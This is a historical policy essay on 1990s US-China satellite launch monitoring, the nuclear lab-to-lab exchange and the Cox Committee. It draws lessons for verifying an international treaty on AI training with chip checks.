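Many of the recorded lapses came from American carelessness, such as unlocked cabinets and broken door seals. But an incident logged in 1995 suggests that the monitors deterred some attempts to learn more. As soon as a monitor left the room, a Chinese engineer asked how the satellite's solar panels unfolded, and the American engineer declined to answer. David Tarbell, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the monitors, knew of no evidence that unescorted access had led to a transfer that significantly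 affected national security.

The monitors tried to stop China from learning about American equipment and gathered little evidence about what China was doing with its own, so their job was almost the reverse of a treaty inspector's. China resisted when guarding a satellite meant watching Chinese engineers work on Chinese equipment. In September 1992, Chinese engineers were working on their rocket's guidance equipment in a bay from which they could also reach the underside of a Swedish satellite. An American representative tried to watch, but the commander of the launch site refused to allow it. Chinese officials argued that work on their own rocket was not a joint operation and that the monitor was overzealous.

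A treaty limiting AI training would require much more access than China refused to give on that occasion. The launches show that Beijing once let foreign monitors guard foreign property on a military base for several weeks at a time, but they are much weaker evidence that it would let inspectors examine Chinese property.

### The failed launches

The most serious accusations of technology transfer concerned meetings that no monitor attended. In January 1995 a Chinese rocket exploded and destroyed a satellite built by Hughes, and in February 1996 another rocket exploded and destroyed a satellite built by Loral. After the second explosion, insurers wanted someone outside China to confirm that the Chinese engineers had found the fault.

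Loral formed a committee of satellite companies to review the Chinese investigation. According to *China*, the Congressional Research Service's chronology of the affair, the committee met in California and then in Beijing, interviewed more than 100 Chinese engineers and technical staff with no monitor present, and produced over 200 pages of data and analysis. Loral admitted that the committee had given China a report before consulting the State Department's licensing officials.

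China's space rockets and long-range nuclear missiles share designs, so advice that made one more reliable might also improve the other. Loral replied that China had itself traced the fault to a defective solder joint, and that no significant technology had changed hands. China then reported 27 successful launches in a row between October 1996 and the end of 2002. This raised suspicions that American advice had helped, but Chinese engineers had strong reasons to fix their rockets anyway.

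It was also unclear which US agency was responsible. The Commerce Department had approved the release of data from Hughes's investigation of the 1995 failure. A House committee under Representative Christopher Cox later concluded that Hughes and Loral had passed on missile design information without the required State Department licences, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions*. For nearly three years, Commerce's satellite licences had not required monitors, according to the committee's overview, republished by CBS News. Loral settled with the government for $20 million in 2002, and Hughes and its new owner Boeing settled for $32 million in 2003.

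Verified chips would sometimes fail too. If a chip in Shanghai stopped responding to location checks, American and Chinese engineers would have to work out whether the cause was a fault or tampering, and their discussion might reveal how to defeat the check. Negotiators would do well to agree in advance who may attend the investigation and what each side may learn from it. The 1988 agreement's provisions on launch failure covered the debris in detail but not the inquiry into the cause.

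### How the laboratories began working together

The laboratory exchange grew out of personal contacts. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, traces them to 1978, when a delegation of Chinese scientists visited the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and helped start the exchange, so this is a supporter's account.

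China was sometimes the more open side. In 1990 it let five Americans visit its nuclear test site at Lop Nur, although it knew that only two were weapons scientists and the others worked in or with intelligence. In 1994 Chinese visitors asked to see the American test site in Nevada, and the US Energy Department refused.

Openness also had limits in China. Hecker spent a week in October 1994 with the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), which designs the country's nuclear weapons. The academy conducted a nuclear test that week without his knowledge.

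The State Department approved a formal laboratory exchange programme in July 1994. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) describes it from the perspective of a project manager at Sandia, one of the three American weapons laboratories involved. The two sides jointly set three aims: to develop technology for arms control, to look for technical ways to build trust without exposing secrets, and to form lasting professional relationships. Each side paid for its own contribution, and the United States sent no money to China.

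The American and Chinese scientists shared aims and worked together, but neither group controlled the exchange because both governments supervised it closely. Officials from six American agencies reviewed the programme, and the Chinese scientists needed approval from a military commission. Hecker complains that the American supervision was stifling. It confined the work to nonproliferation and nuclear safeguards, and Los Alamos lost the close ties it had built with Chinese weapons scientists.

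### What they built

Prindle's list of projects from mid-1998 shows how much was still only a plan.

| Project | Main Chinese partner | Status in mid-1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting and accounting for nuclear material | CAEP and the civilian China Institute of Atomic Energy | Demonstration that summer |
| Modelling how material released into the air spreads | CAEP | Under way since June 1997 |
| Scientists' role in export control | CAEP | One workshop held in August 1997 |
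| Tracking nuclear material in transit | CAEP | Due to start in November 1998 |
| Analysing data from test-ban monitoring | CAEP | Agreed in principle for 1999 |
| Simulating on-site inspections | CAEP | Under discussion |
| Monitoring the production and storage of nuclear material remotely | CAEP and the civilian institute | Workshop proposed for 1999 |

The main piece of joint equipment was a demonstration system in a vault-like room near Beijing that held real nuclear material. China provided the room, the material and the instruments that measured it without opening or damaging it. The Americans provided sensors, a computer that displayed entries and alarms, and accounting software. Scientists from both countries had written the specifications together.

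The system showed Chinese officials how to protect their own material from theft, but it did not let American inspectors check whether China was keeping a promise. A senior CAEP manager told the Americans in May 1998 that the academy had to limit its work on nuclear materials to protecting China's own materials.

The tracking system would have been more similar to location verification for chips. CAEP and Sandia planned to adapt an American system that tracked shipments of nuclear material remotely and authenticated its reports. Neither Prindle nor Hecker reports that they deployed it.

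Some arms control work relies on an information barrier, which confirms a fact about a warhead without revealing its design. A detector measures the radiation from a closed container, and a computer compares the reading with a threshold both sides have agreed on, such as a minimum amount of plutonium. The inspector sees only a yes or a no, because an expert might be able to work out the design from the detailed reading. The owner has to trust that the computer won't leak the reading, and the inspector has to trust that the owner hasn't rigged the equipment. FlexHEG designers face the same difficulty when a chip reports only that a training run stayed below a limit.

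Neither account contains any sign that American and Chinese scientists built an information barrier. People who think they did may have in mind American work with Russia. Prindle warned in 1998 against confusing the two programmes, which differed in scope, funding and procedures.

Such a device might have been useful in 1996, when the Americans proposed studying the seismic signals from mining in both countries so that analysts would not mistake a mine blast for a nuclear test. CAEP replied that this was outside its work. The institute that had run China's nuclear tests also declined, because it feared that the data would help foreigners calculate the strength of past explosions. Chinese data-centre operators could worry about power readings too, if the readings revealed details of a model as well as the size of a training run.

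The export-control workshop may have had more influence inside China. Eighteen CAEP scientists travelled 28 hours to attend it, in the same week that Beijing issued new rules on nuclear exports. A CAEP representative said afterwards that the government had to listen to the academy because the academy's scientists knew which technologies were critical. An AI treaty would likewise need Chinese engineers confident enough to tell their government whether a check was safe to accept.

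### The Cox Committee

The House set up the Cox Committee in 1998 to investigate the satellite companies. That October the committee widened its inquiry to spying at the weapons laboratories. A Chinese informant had approached the CIA in Taiwan in 1995 with evidence that China had obtained details of American warheads. The committee approved a classified report in December 1998 and published a declassified version in May 1999.

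The committee listed dozens of security lapses at launch sites but found no witness who could confirm that controlled technology had leaked through them. It added that this did not prove there had been no leaks. A reply from China, *A Story With a Beginning, But No End* (1999), called the chapter the most ridiculous part of the report. The monitors had kept their logs as an internal tool for correcting mistakes, but the committee used them as evidence of danger. Records of chip inspections could be used the same way. Critics could cite a log that notes every missing seal, and inspectors who know this may write down less.

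By then, Congress had already passed a 1998 law that returned satellite licensing to the State Department, made launch monitors compulsory, and required the Pentagon to recruit and train permanent monitoring staff. The United States gained this better monitoring system just as the launches in China stopped. The Congressional Research Service reports that, as of October 2003, China had carried out no commercial satellite launches since 2000, and that American sanctions over weapons proliferation had banned satellite exports there since September 2001.

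The laboratory exchange ended sooner. The committee suggested that weapons scientists from the two countries had been meeting without proper controls. Lawrence Livermore, one of the participating laboratories, rejected this in *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999), saying that elaborate controls had been in place from the start. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained warhead secrets by spying, but saw possible value in scientific contacts and wanted them assessed separately. Hecker says that Congress and American agencies strongly discouraged further contact, and that the Chinese government then cut off all contact between the laboratories for several years.

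American domestic politics therefore damaged both arrangements, even though the satellite launches were monitored and six agencies oversaw the laboratory exchange. Critics claimed the exchange was unsupervised when it was in fact strictly supervised. The danger remains, since Hecker finds a recent congressional report on Chinese access to Energy Department research alarmingly similar to Cox's.

### What survived

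When Hecker visited Beijing in January 2004, Hu Side, a former head of CAEP, wanted to resume the exchange. China asked for a letter from a senior American official confirming that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides. Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons programme, could get the Bush administration to agree that the cooperation had been legal, but not that it had been beneficial. China never received the letter, and the direct programme between the weapons laboratories did not restart.

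Hu explained that the wording mattered because many people in China had believed the Cox report's claim that the country's weapons depended on stolen designs. The scientists who had built the weapons, and who favoured cooperation, lost respect even among their families and friends. If the United States accused China of using chip verification to steal secrets, the Chinese engineers who had vouched for verification could lose respect in the same way.

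Civilian work recovered better. In 2005 the American laboratories held another demonstration at the Chinese civilian institute. Before the 2008 Olympics, the two countries improved security at 11 Chinese facilities that held radioactive material. They also cooperated on a nuclear security training centre, which opened in Beijing in 2016. Hecker believes that these methods eventually reached China's military sites through the civilian institute, but American scientists could no longer visit those sites to check.

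The people in these exchanges mattered as much as the equipment. By 1994 five Chinese specialists had completed long visits to American laboratories, and they later formed the core of China's system for accounting for nuclear material. Hecker moved to Stanford University in 2005 and held workshops with many of the same Chinese scientists for almost two decades, with younger researchers joining on both sides. The workshops gave no one the power to inspect anything, but they continued through several changes of government.

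The practices that lasted were mostly those China could use for its own purposes. Careful accounting of nuclear material helps protect a country against theft, whether or not a treaty exists. Badges, escorts and sealed crates at launch sites had no such use once American satellites stopped coming. Similarly, if chip sales stopped, a data centre would be more likely to keep up an inventory that helps protect its expensive equipment than a report that only the Commerce Department reads.

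Cooperation also had a drawback that American critics would stress. Hecker thinks that Chinese visitors wanted to learn how American laboratories worked more than to collect particular secrets, and that CAEP later rebuilt itself along similar lines. He judges that CAEP now competes with the United States in most of the technologies for maintaining nuclear weapons without testing them. China learned much of this from open publications and from scientists returning from abroad, so the exchange may have added little. But a programme that taught Chinese engineers to test secure chips could also help them design better chips.

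### Whether the joint work left more trust

Nobody appears to have measured trust after either arrangement, or compared the two. The best sign that the exchange left some goodwill is that Hu wanted to resume it. However, Hu also had a practical motive. He told Hecker that working with the Americans would improve China's basic science at lower cost. China's launch company may have been just as keen to win back its American customers.

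The surviving contacts are also a biased sample, because scientists who enjoyed working together kept meeting, while officials who distrusted the exchange had no reason to attend. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) reported that, 15 years after the Cox report, the physicist Hui Zhang was still calling for the laboratories to resume their work, starting with less sensitive topics.

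The exchange also does not explain the main arms control success of those years, the nuclear test ban treaty, because the two governments agreed to its intrusive checks before their scientists had practised any of them together. Medeiros (2001) recalls that the United States and China began talks on a test ban in 1994 with seemingly irreconcilable positions, including on verification. Both signed the treaty in 1996, although neither has ratified it. The laboratories held their first workshops also in 1996 and did not begin joint projects until 1997.
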